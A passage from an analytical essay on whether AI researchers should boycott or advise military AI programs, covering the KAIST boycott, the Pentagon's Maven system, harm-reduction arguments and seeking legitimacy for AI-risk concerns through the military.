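The boycott worked quickly partly because KAIST could not hire replacements for the signers. A university wants to belong to the international research community, and the signers were prominent members of it. The signers also risked little by refusing, since few of them probably depended on KAIST for money or jobs.

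But KAIST also gave up little by making the promise. If Shin was telling the truth about the university's intentions, the boycott produced a public statement but didn't change KAIST's plans. The center stayed open. According to NDTV, it would work on command systems, navigation for large unmanned submarines, aircraft training, and object recognition and tracking. Software that tracks objects could also help an autonomous weapon follow a target.

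A boycott with a narrow demand can legitimize whatever the demand doesn't cover. When the signers called off their boycott, they praised KAIST's commitment to the "responsible use of artificial intelligence in the development of weapons". Some of the world's best-known AI researchers had now spoken favorably of a little-known military laboratory.

There is no public sign that KAIST has withdrawn its promise, but nobody outside the university seems to have checked whether KAIST kept it. The boycott clearly did not stop South Korea from pursuing military AI. In October 2026 the defense ministry opened the first of five planned AI hubs with Ajou University, to train robots for jobs such as clearing mines (Jhoo, 2026, *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*). In December Hanwha announced a contract to develop AI that helps commanders assess a battle and plan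 operations (류, 2026, *한화시스템, 전장 판단 돕는 국방 특화 AI 개발…2030년까지 구축*). Neither project is an autonomous weapon of the kind KAIST promised not to build, but Hanwha is still developing command systems, which were on the KAIST center's list in 2018.

### When refusal does more than hand over the work

Whether a refusal leaves a job undone depends heavily on how many other people could do it. Suppose a program needs one adviser, and each of the other qualified candidates has a 10 percent chance of accepting, independently of the rest. With five other candidates, the chance that all of them also refuse is 59 percent. With 50, it is about half a percent.

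In 2026, the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for the language model in the Maven Smart System. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily start using other models, because fitting them into classified systems takes a lot of work. A sole supplier can therefore cause real delay by refusing to cooperate. But Michael added that this would never happen again, and the department has since signed with several companies, so a supplier may be able to cause such a delay only once.

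Refusal can be more effective when people coordinate than when they decide independently. If all 51 candidates agree to refuse and keep their word, the post stays empty. The agreement is fragile, since members of another profession may gladly step in, as psychologists did when psychiatrists refused to advise interrogators. Researchers could each promise to refuse only if 40 others promised the same, so nobody would give up a job for a boycott too small to work.

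Refusal can also matter when many others are willing to do the work, if the program needs a well-known person's approval more than their labor. The missile-defense program had thousands of applicants in 1985, but none of them could give it the approval of a physicist who opposed it. Few people's approval matters this much, and it matters only while officials, legislators or company staff care what those people think.

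### Expecting others to reduce the harm

The break-even calculation assumes that a program grows only because of the adviser's name, but the adviser's skill can also make it grow. Suppose officials will field the 100 systems only if they expect a failure rate below 8.5 percent. They cancel the program at the ordinary adviser's rate of 9 percent but go ahead at the better adviser's rate of 8 percent. Expected failures rise from 0 to 8, even if nobody outside the program has heard of the better adviser.

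Some critics of harm reduction suspect that when officials announce they will build a dangerous system no matter what, their institutions are counting on careful people to come and make it safer. That help is part of what makes the system feasible. The announcement attracts help whether or not it is true, so it isn't proof that the work would go ahead anyway.

Defenders of this work sometimes compare it to handing out clean needles to drug users. Needle exchanges prevent infections, and they are easy to justify if people would inject with or without them. A defense ministry, however, plans years ahead and can include safety researchers' expected help in its plans.

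The objection needs evidence that officials would have held back without safety researchers' help, and Maven suggests that they often would not. In 2017 the Maven team sent its software to special operations troops in Somalia, who found it useless and disconnected it. The next year, the software spread to more than 60 sites. Officials who were willing to field it in that state evidently did not need safety researchers' help to go ahead. The objection is more plausible for fully autonomous weapons, which an official may be afraid to approve until someone shows that they are reliable.

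A researcher with this worry could make their help conditional, for instance by joining only after officials commit in writing to a maximum failure rate and a way to measure it. If they refuse, the researcher learns something about how much the officials care about safety.

### Legitimacy from the military

Some people in AI safety hope the military will instead legitimize their concerns. They argue that governments already have plenty of proposals for slowing or controlling dangerous AI, but that these proposals lack respectability. A senator who laughs at a computer scientist's fear of uncontrollable AI might listen to a general. On this view, military interest would be valuable even if the military's own safety research were worthless. Researchers would not have to persuade the whole Pentagon, because its many headquarters act fairly independently and one influential office might be enough.

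This is credibility transfer with the roles reversed, and it fits the finding that the American public trusts the military more than machine-learning researchers do. But the precedent from climate policy is discouraging. In 2007 a panel of retired American generals and admirals called climate change a "threat multiplier". Environmental groups quoted the phrase for years, but a major climate bill still died in the Senate in 2010.

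Critics answer that seeking respectability through the military has serious drawbacks, and that military leaders have good reason to limit outsiders' influence. They also worry about how officers will interpret "AI risk," since the officers in Manson's book talk a great deal about the risk of falling behind. General Chris Donahue, who expanded Maven's use in support of Ukraine, told Manson, "Your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this." An official with that outlook who becomes convinced that AI could be catastrophically powerful may decide that the United States has to build it first.

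Another objection is that foreign governments could demand concessions in return for cooperating if they knew that Washington badly wanted to prevent an AI disaster. This seems less serious, because a government that has to bargain for restraint is still better off than one that doesn't want restraint.

Safety researchers also don't need a job on a weapons program to try to make military AI safer. They can brief officers on how AI systems escape control, or testify to a defense committee, without attaching their names to a weapon.
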